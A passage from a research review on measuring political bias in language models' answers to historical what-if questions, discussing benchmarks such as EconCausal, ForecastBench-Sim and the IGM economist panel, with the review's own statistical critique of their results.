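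Reversing the wording of a question is a related technique. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues and reversed each question, for example asking whether Russia was justified in attacking Ukraine in 2022 and then whether it was unjustified. This catches models that tend to say yes, but it does not test whether they favour a party. Some pairs were not true opposites. In one pair, the questions were whether the Palestinians are entitled to their land and whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs, and a person can consistently say yes to both. Mirrored what-if questions should be checked for the same flaw.

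A model may also give a stock answer that ignores the episode. To test for this, the researcher changes one fact that ought to change the answer. The Carter question could add that, in this version of history, the Soviet Union discovered vast new oilfields in 1981 and its economy boomed. Anyone, left or right, should then expect the Cold War to last longer. If the model's answer doesn't change, the facts of the episode probably have little effect on it.

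Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used a version of this control in *ForecastBench-Sim*, which is based on the computer strategy game Freeciv. They copied a saved game, switched one civilisation's government to a republic, and asked models to forecast the outcome. They also gave one model, Claude Opus 4.5, a placebo with conditional wording that changed nothing in the game. Its Brier score barely changed with the placebo, from 0.169 to 0.165, but rose to 0.360 with the real change of government. The model was therefore responding to the changed fact and not just to the word "if", though this doesn't show that it responded correctly.

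The size of a model's revision matters as well as its direction. In a larger *ForecastBench-Sim* study, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave models a new fact about a game and let them revise their forecasts. When the fact meaningfully changed the probability, the models revised in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time, but often by the wrong amount. A researcher looking for ideology could compare the effects of two equally strong facts, one welcome to the left and one to the right. If the first moves the answer by 30 points and the second by 10, the model resembles Tetlock's experts, who discounted archive discoveries that went against their views.

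Obscure or invented episodes test whether a model is repeating a familiar verdict. Its training data may contain thousands of explanations of the end of the Cold War, but few or none of a bank failure in one provincial town in the 1890s. If a leaning persists in obscure cases, that suggests the model is applying a general commitment. If it disappears, the model probably picked it up from accounts of the famous episodes. Invented episodes need to differ from real ones in more than names, because a model will recognise the assassination of an archduke even if he is called something else.

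Finally, the researcher should ask every question in several wordings, to rule out effects of phrasing. Aldahoul and colleagues measured agreement between wordings with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. When they reworded the instruction in their survey questions, kappa averaged about 0.7. They concluded that the wording hardly mattered, which seems generous, because if answers split evenly between two options, a kappa of 0.7 means that about 15 percent of them changed. Repeating an identical prompt gave a median above 0.95 on a similar measure, so most of the instability came from the wording.

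Alali and colleagues found that models' stances shifted more under stronger interventions, which included adding arguments and translating the question. The models kept the same stance across all interventions in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five of the 24 issues, and the much smaller Mistral-7B on 19. Translating the prompt had the largest effect, so a test of political leaning should keep the language fixed or vary it deliberately.

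### What counts as one respondent

Tetlock's 94 specialists had separate educations and careers. Language models are fewer and more alike, since many belong to the same family or learned from overlapping text. Testing 43 models may therefore provide much less information than testing 43 people. Asking one model the same question a thousand times gives a precise estimate for that model but doesn't show how other models would answer.

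To test a claim about one named model, a researcher needs a large sample of episodes. A claim about language models in general requires many models, preferably from different developers. In either case, ten paraphrases of a question should not count as ten independent observations. The researcher can average the answers to the paraphrases first, or add a term to the regression for the question they share.

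Another option is to give one model many personas, short descriptions of people for it to play. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, did this with 200,000 personas on seven models, using the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) covered 14 to 35 percent of the political space, while those with 70 billion or more covered up to 49 percent. Personas can therefore supply the variation in L that default models lack.

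But a model that gives hawkish what-if answers while playing a retired general has shown only that it can play one, and its answers to an ordinary user may be quite different. Personas are more useful for checking the test itself. If a persona's measured commitments are strong and the test still finds no effect on its what-if answers, the test is probably too weak to detect a leaning.

The researcher also has to measure each persona's commitments rather than rely on its label. When Bernardelle and colleagues added explicit political descriptions to personas, the right-wing authoritarian descriptions moved every model as intended, but the left-wing libertarian descriptions moved three of the four smallest models to the right on economics.

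### How the format of a question can create a position

Many early tests of political bias made models choose from a fixed list of answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, a 2024 paper by Paul Röttger and colleagues, found that models gave substantially different answers when they could reply freely, and that the answers also depended on how the prompt forced a choice. A model with no settled position still has to pick an answer from the list, which the researcher may then record as a political view.

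In an extreme case, Aldahoul and colleagues gave policy questions to the base version of Mistral Nemo, and it answered "Support" to every item when that option came first and "Oppose" to every item when the order was reversed. They excluded the model from that comparison. A researcher who had used only one order could have mistaken its answers for opinions.

Later work suggests that forcing a model to choose between fixed answers can distort a leaning without necessarily creating it. As Bernardelle and colleagues report in their review of earlier research, Wright and colleagues (2024) found that closed and open questions can produce different results, and Röttger and colleagues (2026) later found persistent biases on particular issues when using realistic requests for writing help. Aldahoul and colleagues put political questions from real ChatGPT conversations to five newer models and had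 three other models judge the replies. The judges classified 64 to 80 percent of each newer model's replies as neutral, but the rest leaned liberal on balance for every model. The survey results had also leaned liberal, although the survey did not allow neutral answers.

The same study shows how much a model's apparent politics can depend on the task. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when it voted on bills as a member of Congress, and among the most liberal when it answered a survey as a voter. Phi 3.5 MoE did the reverse. The two tasks differed in both role and format, so either could have caused the change.

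Models were also less consistent in some formats than in others. The researchers coded survey answers as +1 or −1 and calculated their variance, which is 0 if all the answers fall on one side and 1 if they split evenly. The models averaged 0.60, about the same as strongly partisan voters. A model with that variance gives roughly 82 percent of its answers on one side. For votes on bills and court cases, the researchers coded whether the model sided with the Republican or the Democratic majority. The median was 0.99 for court cases, close to an even split. The researchers describe the votes on bills as scattered too, but the median for bills was 0.66, not far above the survey figure. They think the votes are scattered because the text of a bill or case rarely makes its political direction obvious.

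Historical what-ifs may resemble court cases in this respect. "Would the Cold War have lasted beyond 1991?" sounds less partisan than "Do you support stricter gun laws?", so a model's political lean on a survey might poorly predict its answers to what-ifs. That result would be evidence against a hidden ideology, at least of the kind the survey measures.

In a better test, researchers ask a what-if openly, as a user would, and coders record which outcome the model presents as likely. The coding needs care, because labeling a reply's ideology does not record that outcome. For example, the ChatGPT conversations included 66 prompts about Nazi alternate history, and the judges classified 59 percent of the replies by Grok 4.1 Fast as conservative. That label describes how the replies seemed to the judges, who agreed with one another only modestly (a kappa of 0.38 across all the conversations).

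### Refusals

A model may decline to answer a what-if or say that nobody can know. If the researcher scores every such refusal as a middle position, the model looks more moderate than its answers are. Suppose a model declines 60 of 100 questions and gives 30 left-coded answers and 10 right-coded ones. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), its average lean is −0.2 if refusals count as zero and −0.5 if they are left out. Neither figure describes the model well, because a refusal is not the same as a neutral answer, and the missing answers might not have resembled the rest.

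In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) first modelled whether a language model responds at all, then estimated the leaning of its open-ended responses. They used an inventory of 105 political items and trained versions of two model families to be liberal or conservative as reference points. Ordinary models often avoided the items, which led them to question earlier claims of partisan bias.

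The wording of the prompt affects how often models refuse. Several of the models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested declined to take positions when asked to answer as a language model rather than as a voter. Only 33 of the 43 models took a stance on at least half the items under every wording. A study that excluded models that often refused could end up with an unusually opinionated sample.

Refusals can also have a political pattern. A model might readily describe how much worse the 1930s would have been without the New Deal, yet call it too speculative to say whether the recovery would have been faster without it. Each reply looks reasonable on its own, so a researcher should include the direction of the question as a predictor in the first-stage regression, to see whether the model declines more often when one particular side would welcome the answer. The researcher should code "The evidence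 does not settle this" separately from refusals, because it is a judgement about the evidence.

### How far the supposed change lies from anything observed

Some what-ifs leave far more room for general commitments than others, and statisticians can measure part of the difference. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, studied model dependence, which is how much an estimate changes when the analyst changes the assumptions of a statistical model but keeps the same data. For example, a straight line and a gentle curve can fit the same data equally well and give nearly the same answer within the data's range. Outside that range their answers diverge, and the data cannot show which is right. If one more year of education adds $1,000 to someone's annual income, a straight line implies that 50 more years would add $50,000.

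King and Zeng's companion paper, *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), proves that inferences further from the data depend more on the assumptions behind them. The proof covers nearly all the statistical models political scientists use, and it requires little more than that the outcome does not jump abruptly as conditions change.

King and Zeng offer two checks on how far an imagined case lies from real ones. The first can be pictured as a board where each real case is a nail, positioned by its characteristics, and a rubber band is stretched around all the nails. An imagined case outside the band requires extrapolation. The second check measures the distance between the imagined case and each real one. The analyst divides the gap on each characteristic by that characteristic's full range in the data, then averages the results. Gaps of 20, 40 and 0 percent of the range give a distance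 of 0.2. The analyst then counts the real cases nearby, which in King and Zeng's data on countries meant within about 0.1.

King and Zeng applied this to what-ifs about democracy. A Poland that became an autocracy in 1990, just after it became a democracy, falls inside the band. About a quarter of the data lies within 0.15 of this hypothetical Poland, because the world has had autocracies that otherwise resembled Poland. Canada as an autocracy in 1996 falls outside the band, and only a few real cases lie within 0.15 of it. King and Zeng then imagined every full democracy as an autocracy and every autocracy as a full democracy, year by year. Of the 5,814 resulting cases, 71.6 percent required extrapolation. Comparisons were much easier to find for democracies turned into autocracies (54 percent inside the band) than for autocracies turned into democracies (18 percent).

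If a language model's general commitments fill the gaps that evidence leaves, they should matter more as the supposed change moves further from observed cases. To test this, the researcher can score each what-if by its distance from observed cases, D, and add a term k × L × D to the regression, where L is political lean. A positive k would mean that lean has more influence on remote what-ifs. If lean had the same influence at every distance, that would fit less well with the idea that commitments only stand in for missing facts.

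The distance between a counterfactual and real cases depends on which characteristics the analyst includes, and many historical what-ifs do not fit well into a table of countries and years. *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a reply to critics of the method, argues that researchers are rarely certain of their statistical assumptions and so should check them against the data. The distance also measures only the starting point of a what-if. Leaders often survive assassination attempts, so an archduke who lives through June 1914 is close to many real cases, but a claim about Europe in 1950 that starts from his survival depends on a long chain of further guesses. The regression should include the number of years between the antecedent and the consequent as a separate variable.

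### Worlds that can run again

None of these methods reveals the true answer to a historical what-if. Researchers can find the true answer in a simulated world, because they can return to an earlier moment, change something and run the simulation again. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, built a programme around this idea. Its *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* noted that little earlier research had measured the accuracy of counterfactual forecasts, even though organisations regularly draw lessons from them.

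Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. Forecasters read a 57-page report on a game of Civilization V that the computer had played against itself. They then answered questions such as whether the Inca, who had become the strongest power by turn 500, would still have done so if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers had run the altered game repeatedly, so they could score the answers. Thirty "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, answered about 100 such questions across four simulations. Their team came first, 0.6 standard deviations above a control group of students training in intelligence analysis. One forecaster calculated how often each outcome had occurred in 50 sample games before reading the report, a habit that limits the influence of a favourite theory.

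*ForecastBench-Sim* applies the same idea to language models. Lee, Merrill and colleagues replayed each saved world 1,000 times to estimate the true probabilities. In one set of questions, 24 models forecast an epidemic among 5,000 simulated people, with and without a vaccination campaign. All 23 models that answered every vaccination question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better. But without the vaccine, only seven of the 24 beat a textbook epidemic formula that used only the report. On the Freeciv questions with no clear favourite, no model did better than forecasting the average outcome from other games. Models can therefore get what-ifs wrong for reasons unrelated to politics.

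These questions are about cities, treasuries and infections, not left-right politics. A researcher could add politics by writing one version of the epidemic report in which a left-wing government ran the vaccination campaign and another in which a right-wing government did. The program ignores the label, so the true answer is the same in both versions, and any consistent difference between a model's forecasts must be an error caused by the label. Tests against published economic findings also count errors in each political direction, but they cannot hold the true answer constant as exactly.

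Simulations have limits as a source of truth. The replays start from the complete state of the world, while the models see only a report, so some error is unavoidable. The games are also well known, and models have probably read about their rules. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer asked whether results from Civilization would carry over to real events, Tetlock called that the really big question. The rules also reflect the designers' general commitments, for example about how a republic affects trade. A model that forecasts badly in such a world may have a different theory from the designers, and rerunning the game cannot show which theory fits the Cold War better.

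## Tests on economic policy: do models' errors lean towards the state or the market?

In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee and colleagues scored the predictions of 20 models against published economic research, whose findings come from the real world rather than from a game. Most of the models predicted more accurately when the published finding suited supporters of active government. A model with no political leaning could produce much of this pattern, even though it looks like a leaning.

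### From published findings to contested items

The questions come from a larger collection of economic findings. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) built it for *EconCausal* from 5,006 working papers that later appeared in eight leading economics and finance journals. They ran each paper through a language model three times to extract causes, outcomes and the direction of each effect (increase, decrease, no significant effect or mixed), and kept only the cause-outcome pairs that appeared at least twice. Three other models then scored the entries for quality, and the researchers dropped the weakest 27.3 percent, leaving 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers. Economics professors checked a sample and approved 86.6 percent of the entries in it that had survived the filter, so the answer key is good but imperfect.

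One entry concerns a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour during a regional recession. This is New Jersey's 1992 increase, famous because the economists David Card and Alan Krueger found no loss of fast-food jobs compared with neighbouring Pennsylvania. The model receives a short description of the setting, the cause and the outcome measured, and has to predict the direction of the effect that the study reported.

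To find the politically contested items, Lee and colleagues asked four models, one each from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families, about every finding. Without showing them the study's result, they asked which direction a supporter of active government would expect and which a supporter of free markets would expect. They told the models to give different answers only where the disagreement came directly from the divide between government and market. The effect of a minimum wage on employment qualifies, for example, but that of an oil price shock on inflation does not. An item counted as contested if at least three of the four models gave different answers for the two sides and the majority answers for the two sides also differed.

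This produced 1,056 contested items, about a tenth of the collection. The published finding matched one side's expectation in 878 of them, the pro-government side's in 507 and the pro-market side's in 371. The other 178 matched neither, so they cannot show a political direction.

Two economics professors reviewed the labels on 126 items and judged about 94 and 98 percent of them correct. That is reassuring, but approving a plausible label is easier than writing the same one independently. The labelling models also saw each paper's title, which sometimes reveals the result.

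The labelling models came from the same families as the models that later took the test, which creates a further risk. If the labelling models tended to attribute whatever answer they believed to the supporter of active government, the pro-government items would include more of the items that models get right anyway, and a gap would appear even if models had no political leaning. The professors' review makes a large effect unlikely, but it could not detect a small one.

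### Results for 20 models

Lee and colleagues calculated two measures for each model:

accuracy gap = accuracy where the finding fits the pro-government expectation − accuracy where it fits the pro-market expectation

directional error score = 100 × (pro-government errors − pro-market errors) / all errors

An error is pro-government if the model gives the direction that a supporter of active government would expect. If a model makes 100 errors, of which 50 are pro-government, 40 are pro-market and 10 are neither, its score is +10.

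The table gives results for nine of the models and the averages for all 20. Closed models are available only through their developers' services, while anyone can download and run an open model.

| Model | Accuracy, pro-government findings | Accuracy, pro-market findings | Accuracy gap (points) | Directional error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 | +12.5 |
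| Grok 3-mini | 81.1% | 64.4% | +16.6 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 51.1% | 41.8% | +9.3 | −3.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |
| Average of 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3 |
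| Average of 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3 |

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the finding fitted the pro-government expectation. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They fit a trend towards smaller gaps in more recent releases. All 20 are older than the leading models of December 2026.

The two measures can give different results. Llama 3.1-8B had a gap of 9.3 points in favour of pro-government findings, yet its errors leaned slightly pro-market. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 10.2 points and almost no lean in its errors.

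The wording of the prompt made little difference. Lee and colleagues reran 16 of the models with five other prompts, and the average gap stayed between 7 and 10 points for closed models and between 13 and 15 for open ones.

The gap varied more by subject. It was 20.9 points in health care, 18.0 in welfare and redistribution, and −1.0 in taxation. Trade had a positive gap, but only 38 items concern trade, so chance alone could move one model's gap there by about 30 points in either direction. All the figures by subject were calculated before a correction, on 751 scored items rather than 878.

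Pro-market findings might be harder to predict. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5, then paired pro-government and pro-market items of equal difficulty in the same field. Before the correction, matching lowered the average gap only from 11.5 to 10.6 points. GPT-5 mini has a gap of its own, so it may have rated pro-market findings as harder because it predicts them less accurately. In that case, the matched comparison would understate any leaning.

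Models might also favour one direction of effect regardless of politics. In the *EconCausal* paper, Lee and colleagues found that models were right about 78 percent of the time when a study reported an increase and 64 percent when it reported a decrease. If supporters of government intervention expect increases more often, this tendency would produce part of the models' advantage on pro-government findings. Controlling for the direction of effect in a regression on all 878 items reduced that advantage by about a tenth.

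Finally, the researchers tried to steer the models by placing one solved example before each question. Even examples that leaned the same way as the correct answer did not reliably help. A pro-market example reduced the share of pro-market answers by 4.6 points when the correct answer was pro-market, and a pro-government example reduced the share of pro-government answers by 2.8 points when the correct answer was pro-government.

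Lee and colleagues conclude that one example is not enough to correct the asymmetry. But only 125 to 158 questions on each side had a suitable contested example, and in those sets the gap in accuracy was close to zero. Closed models given a pro-government example were 67.5 percent accurate on pro-government findings and 66.9 percent accurate on pro-market ones. The gap evidently depends a good deal on which questions are in the set.

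### What guessing alone would produce

The calculations in this part are this report's own, not Lee and colleagues'. Of the 878 scored items, 57.7 percent have pro-government answers. A hypothetical model could use no economics, only the pattern in its training text that published findings are pro-government slightly more often than not. It would pick the pro-government answer at random 57.7 percent of the time, whatever the question.

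- On the 507 pro-government findings, it is right 57.7 percent of the time.
- On the 371 pro-market findings, it is right 42.3 percent of the time.
- Its accuracy gap is therefore 57.7 − 42.3 = 15.4 points.
- It makes about 214 pro-government errors (57.7 percent of 371) and about 214 pro-market errors (42.3 percent of 507), so its directional error score is almost exactly zero.

This guesser has a larger accuracy gap than the average closed or open model, although its answers are no more pro-government than the published findings.

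Real models have learned some of the answers, which shrinks the gap. If a model had learned 36 percent of the answers and guessed the rest in the same way, it would be right 69 percent of the time, like the average closed model. Its gap would be about 10 points, slightly more than the closed models' average of 8.5. A model that had learned 18 percent would match the open models' average accuracy of 60 percent and have a gap of about 13 points, compared with their actual 14.2. This rough calculation ignores answers of "no effect" and "mixed" and assumes no political leaning, but its gaps are close to the actual averages for both groups.

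Some direct evidence also suggests that models answer at about this rate. Before the correction, 58.1 percent of the correct answers and 59.2 percent of the models' predictions were pro-government.

The robustness checks cannot rule out this explanation. Matching items by difficulty creates a set that is half pro-government and half pro-market. A guesser who still picks the pro-government answer 57.7 percent of the time would have the same gap of 15.4 points on that set, and its directional error score would rise from zero to +15.4. Such guessing could therefore explain why the errors of 18 of the 20 models leaned pro-government after matching. The regression has a similar problem. After all the adjustments, its coefficient for pro-government findings is 0.41, which means the odds of a correct answer are about 50 percent higher for them. The same guesser would have a coefficient of about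 0.62.

Differences between fields could arise in the same way. If 65 percent of health care findings were pro-government and a model guessed pro-government 65 percent of the time, its gap in health care would be 30 points.

On the full set, the directional error score is a better guide to leaning, because a model that guessed the pro-government side at the published rate of 57.7 percent would score zero. A model would get the closed models' average of +2.3 by guessing that side about 59 percent of the time. The open models' +7.3 corresponds to about 61 percent, and Qwen 3-8B's +16.9 to about 66 percent. These rates would be somewhat higher if the calculation allowed for errors that lean neither way. A typical model makes about 270 errors on the scored items, so chance could move its score by up to about 12 points in either direction. Only Qwen 3-8B, Grok 3-mini and, barely, Llama 3.3-70B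 fall outside that range.

The results still support a narrower version of Lee and colleagues' claim. Closed models answer wrongly about 36 percent of the time when the pro-market answer is correct, compared with about 28 percent when the pro-government answer is correct. This difference matters to users whatever its cause. There is also reasonable evidence that a few models, mostly open ones, lean further towards the state than the published findings do, but the evidence is weak for the closed models as a group.

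The published findings are an imperfect standard. Lee and colleagues point out that journals may be selective about which questions and results they publish, and economists' politics correlate with the estimates they publish. A model that follows the literature would copy any slant in it and still score zero for bias.

### Agreement with real economists

Another study seems to find a leaning towards the market. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with 179 economists from the IGM Economic Experts Panel, which regularly asks leading academics how far they agree with statements about economic policy. Gürdal and Torul collected 885 statements published between 2011 and January 2026. They told each model to answer as an expert academic economist, choosing one of five options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and giving a short reason.

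The researchers then recorded whether each model's answer matched each economist's. They compared economists only with others who had responded to the same statement, so the difficulty of a statement could not distort the result. They treated economists at Chicago and the Hoover Institution as market-oriented, and those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as more favourable to government intervention. Thirteen of the 15 models agreed significantly more with the Chicago and Hoover economists than with the other group.

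That figure is easy to misread because its baseline is economists in neither group, such as those at Yale or Princeton. Four of the five flagship models also agreed significantly more with the Harvard, MIT and Berkeley economists than with this baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed 3.8 points more with the Chicago and Hoover economists than with the baseline, and 1.9 points more with those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 1.8 and 1.9 points.

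Only 10 of the 15 models agreed more with Chicago and Hoover than with the other group. Fifteen coin tosses would give at least 10 heads about 15 percent of the time, and models' answers are less independent than coin tosses. Two models gave the same answer 69 percent of the time on average, compared with 39 percent for two economists, so counts such as 13 of 15, or Lee and colleagues' 17 of 20, are weaker evidence than they look.

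Abstentions may also matter. Almost 18 percent of the economists' responses were "no opinion" or abstentions, and the regression appears to include them. The models weren't given these options, so their answers could never match those responses. A group of economists who abstain less would seem closer to every model, even if they held the same views as other economists.

Researchers also disagree about whether a department is a good guide to an economist's politics. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, examined 80 early questions from the same panel and found no tendency for colleagues in the same department to agree with one another. Only 6 percent of responses contradicted the majority view. Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, looked across nearly 200 questions for statements on which answers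 rose and fell together, and found a scale running from state to market. An economist's position on it was related to both department and party. But according to Work in Progress' *Economics is more ideological than economists think* (2017), economists in the middle of the scale work in both kinds of department. A small preference for Chicago economists may therefore have little to do with politics.

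Gürdal and Torul also analysed the models' short explanations and found the opposite result. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write a typical justification for each of the five possible answers to every statement. A separate program converted these justifications and the models' explanations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, which the researchers used to find the justification each explanation most resembled. To find the political direction, they had Claude imitate three real economists, including Daron Acemoglu of MIT and John Cochrane of Hoover. On the 346 statements where the imitations of Acemoglu and Cochrane differed widely, every model except Grok 4.1 (14 of 15) was closer to the imitated Acemoglu.

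This shows that the models' explanations resemble Claude's idea of Acemoglu, not necessarily that they agree with Acemoglu himself. The method also magnifies small differences in similarity. Similarity runs from −1 to 1, and a difference of 0.02 gives the closer justification about seven times as much weight. Gürdal and Torul report that moderate changes to this weighting do not affect their main findings, but acknowledge that relying on Claude for the reference texts could favour Claude models.

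### How both results could hold

A model can agree with market-oriented economists on most statements and still make pro-government errors on contested ones. Many of the panel's statements illustrate textbook economics, such as the benefits of free trade, and economists of all leanings often agree with the market-oriented answer to these.

In an invented example, eight of ten statements have a textbook answer and two are contested. A Chicago economist gives the textbook answer on all eight and the pro-market answer on both contested statements. A Harvard economist gives the textbook answer on five, chooses "uncertain" on the other three, and takes the pro-government side on both contested statements. A model that gives eight textbook answers and two pro-government ones agrees with the Chicago economist on eight statements and with the Harvard economist on seven, even though it agrees with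 the Harvard economist on both contested statements.

Lee and colleagues score a model against the result of a particular study, while Gürdal and Torul measure its agreement with economists. About 15 percent of the panel's statements are about what ought to happen, so a model may agree with an economist because its answers reflect similar values, even if it would predict different effects.

Chupilkin (2025) tested those values separately in *Left Leaning Models*. He told GPT-4o mini that it was, for example, the finance minister of an invented country, and gave it forecasts of a proposed policy's effects. The model then rated its support for the policy from 0 to 100. He varied seven forecast outcomes across 640 scenarios and ran each scenario 100 times. Forecasts of high unemployment lowered the rating by about 16 points, while forecasts of higher inequality or environmental harm each lowered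 it by about 14. High inflation lowered it by 7 points, and faster growth raised it by only 3. Four other models, tested on a stimulus package, also responded most to unemployment.

Chupilkin calls this a left-of-centre orientation, but the weights depend partly on the size of the changes he chose. The growth forecasts differed by 1.5 percentage points, while the inequality forecasts differed by 4 points on the 0-to-100 Gini scale, which is a large difference for a two-year forecast. Chupilkin also gave the model the consequences of each policy, so the test cannot show whether the model would predict them fairly. Human economists' values predict their policy opinions much better than they predict their estimates of policy effects. The same could be true of models, which would then lean left when asked whether a bailout was right, but much less when asked what would have happened without it.

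### From a general effect to one episode

A general policy effect is usually an average over many people, firms or places. If studies showed that rescuing failing banks usually protects lending, that would not settle whether rescuing the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 would have prevented a deep recession. The average may include rescues that failed, and Lehman collapsed when many other banks were also exposed to bad mortgages. A model could be right about bank rescues in general and wrong about Lehman, or the reverse.

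Historical what-ifs also tend to involve larger changes. The New Jersey study compared two neighbouring states in the same recession after one raised its minimum wage by 80 cents an hour. If Congress had passed no federal minimum wage in 1938, employers, unions and state governments across the country might have acted differently. Anyone who applies the New Jersey result to that case has to assume that it would still hold.

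Models are poor at judging when a result carries over to another setting. In a second test in *EconCausal*, Lee and colleagues gave 19 models one study's finding and asked them to predict the result of a similar study elsewhere. In one question, they gave the model the finding that higher subsidies increased insurance take-up in a field experiment in the Chinese province of Jiangxi, and asked it to predict the effect of higher subsidies on a subsidised American insurance exchange.

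In 124 of the 415 pairs, the two studies reached different results. On these pairs, models were right 55.8 percent of the time without the first study's finding and 44.3 percent when given it. Where the studies agreed, the first finding raised accuracy from 83.3 to 87.7 percent. An unrelated finding reduced accuracy by about 4 points in both groups, so the extra text alone does not explain the 11.5-point drop. Three economists who answered a small sample of the questions where the studies disagreed were right 47 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the closed models, so people find these questions hard too.

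This weakness can look like ideology. If a model has learned that bank rescues work and applies that rule to every bank failure in history, its answers will sound consistently pro-government. The same model might apply a pro-market rule about rent control just as rigidly. A researcher who asked only about banks would find a political pattern, although the problem is that the model's answers depend too little on the details of each bank failure.

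Models also rarely predict that a cause made no difference. They did so in only 19 percent of cases where a study had found no significant effect. "It would have changed very little" is often a serious answer to a historical what-if question, and a model that rarely gives it will tend to exaggerate the importance of laws and bailouts, whichever side supported them. This exaggeration could partly offset hindsight bias, which makes real outcomes seem inevitable.

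The economists' panel only partly supports the idea that politics shapes answers wherever evidence is thin. Gordon and Dahl found that economists were about 25 percentage points less likely to be uncertain, and 8 points less likely to reject the majority view, on questions with a large research literature than on questions with none. But the sharpest split in their data, over whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly increase American exports, followed no obvious party line. Models may likewise give unreliable answers about a single episode without leaning consistently to one side. Yanjie He's policy questions, which name a country and a year, come closer to testing this.

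## Tests on policy and open-ended what-ifs: intuition and weak reasoning as rival explanations

For *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He collected 40 policies and events whose effects researchers have measured, from Romania's 1966 abortion ban to the 2009 American car-scrappage scheme. Most of the questions ask what would have happened to some outcome without the policy, so they are historical what-ifs whose answers can be checked against the measured effects. Yanjie He attributes many of the models' wrong answers to intuition, meaning that a model gives the answer most people would expect even where the evidence contradicts it. If that is right, some what-if answers that look political may come from mistaken common sense rather than ideology.

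### Forty policies that might not have happened

Yanjie He labelled each case by how surprising its finding is. In an obvious case, the finding matches what an informed layperson would expect, for example that smaller classes improve children's results. In an ambiguous case, there are reasonable arguments for more than one answer. In a counter-intuitive case, the finding contradicts expectations. For example, when Israeli daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, because the fine replaced a moral obligation with a price.

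Four models answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, giving 8,000 answers, of which 79.6 percent were correct. Twenty-six of the questions were directional, meaning that the model had to choose between "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change".

| Model | 26 directional questions | 8 counter-intuitive directional questions | All 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 96.3% |
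| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | 73.5% | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 64.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 67.6% |

The other 14 were yes-or-no questions about a proposed effect, such as whether New Jersey's minimum-wage rise reduced employment. Models got 98.7 percent of these right, but the correct answer to all 14 is "no", so always answering "no" would have scored 100 percent. The directional questions are more informative, and models got 69.3 percent of them right.

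The prompt made a large difference. With a plain question, directional accuracy was 72.0 percent. Asking the model to think step by step raised it to 93.1 percent, while telling the model that it was an experienced econometrician lowered it to 53.3 percent. Telling the model that some analysts thought the policy had no meaningful effect lowered it the most, to 34.2 percent, about what random guessing among three options would give. "No significant change" is never the correct answer to a directional question, so this prompt always pushed models towards a mistake. But the result also shows that a user's hint can easily change a what-if answer, whatever the model's general commitments are.

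The study's main finding is that step-by-step reasoning helped less on counter-intuitive cases, where it raised directional accuracy by 13.8 points, than on obvious ones, where it raised it by 26.7. In the regression, it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 5 on counter-intuitive cases and about 17 on obvious ones. Yanjie He suggests that the intuitive answer shapes the first step of the reasoning, and that later steps only partly overcome that influence.

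Two counter-intuitive cases were especially hard. Models were right only 39 percent of the time about the daycare fines and 38 percent of the time about American right-to-carry laws, which let people carry concealed handguns. According to the study in the answer key, these laws increased violent crime. Taking the majority answer from ten attempts raised accuracy on counter-intuitive directional questions only from 69.0 to 71.9 percent, so the models were mostly repeating the same mistakes rather than making random slips. A wrong intuition, a political leaning or a misread question could each produce repeated mistakes.

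Yanjie He also found no relationship between accuracy and how often other researchers had cited the original study (p = 0.84), and concluded that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to reason with it. This test is weak because the benchmark includes only studies prominent enough to be in the models' training data, which limits the variation in citations, and because a citation count doesn't show what a particular model has learned. A more direct test would be to ask each model what the daycare study found and compare the reply with its what-if answer.

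### Does intuition explain the errors?

Over all the prompts, directional accuracy was 68.2 percent on obvious cases, 72.9 percent on ambiguous ones and 69.0 percent on counter-intuitive ones. Intuition gives the right answer on obvious cases, so it cannot explain the errors there. If it were the main source of error, accuracy should have been much higher on obvious cases than on the others.

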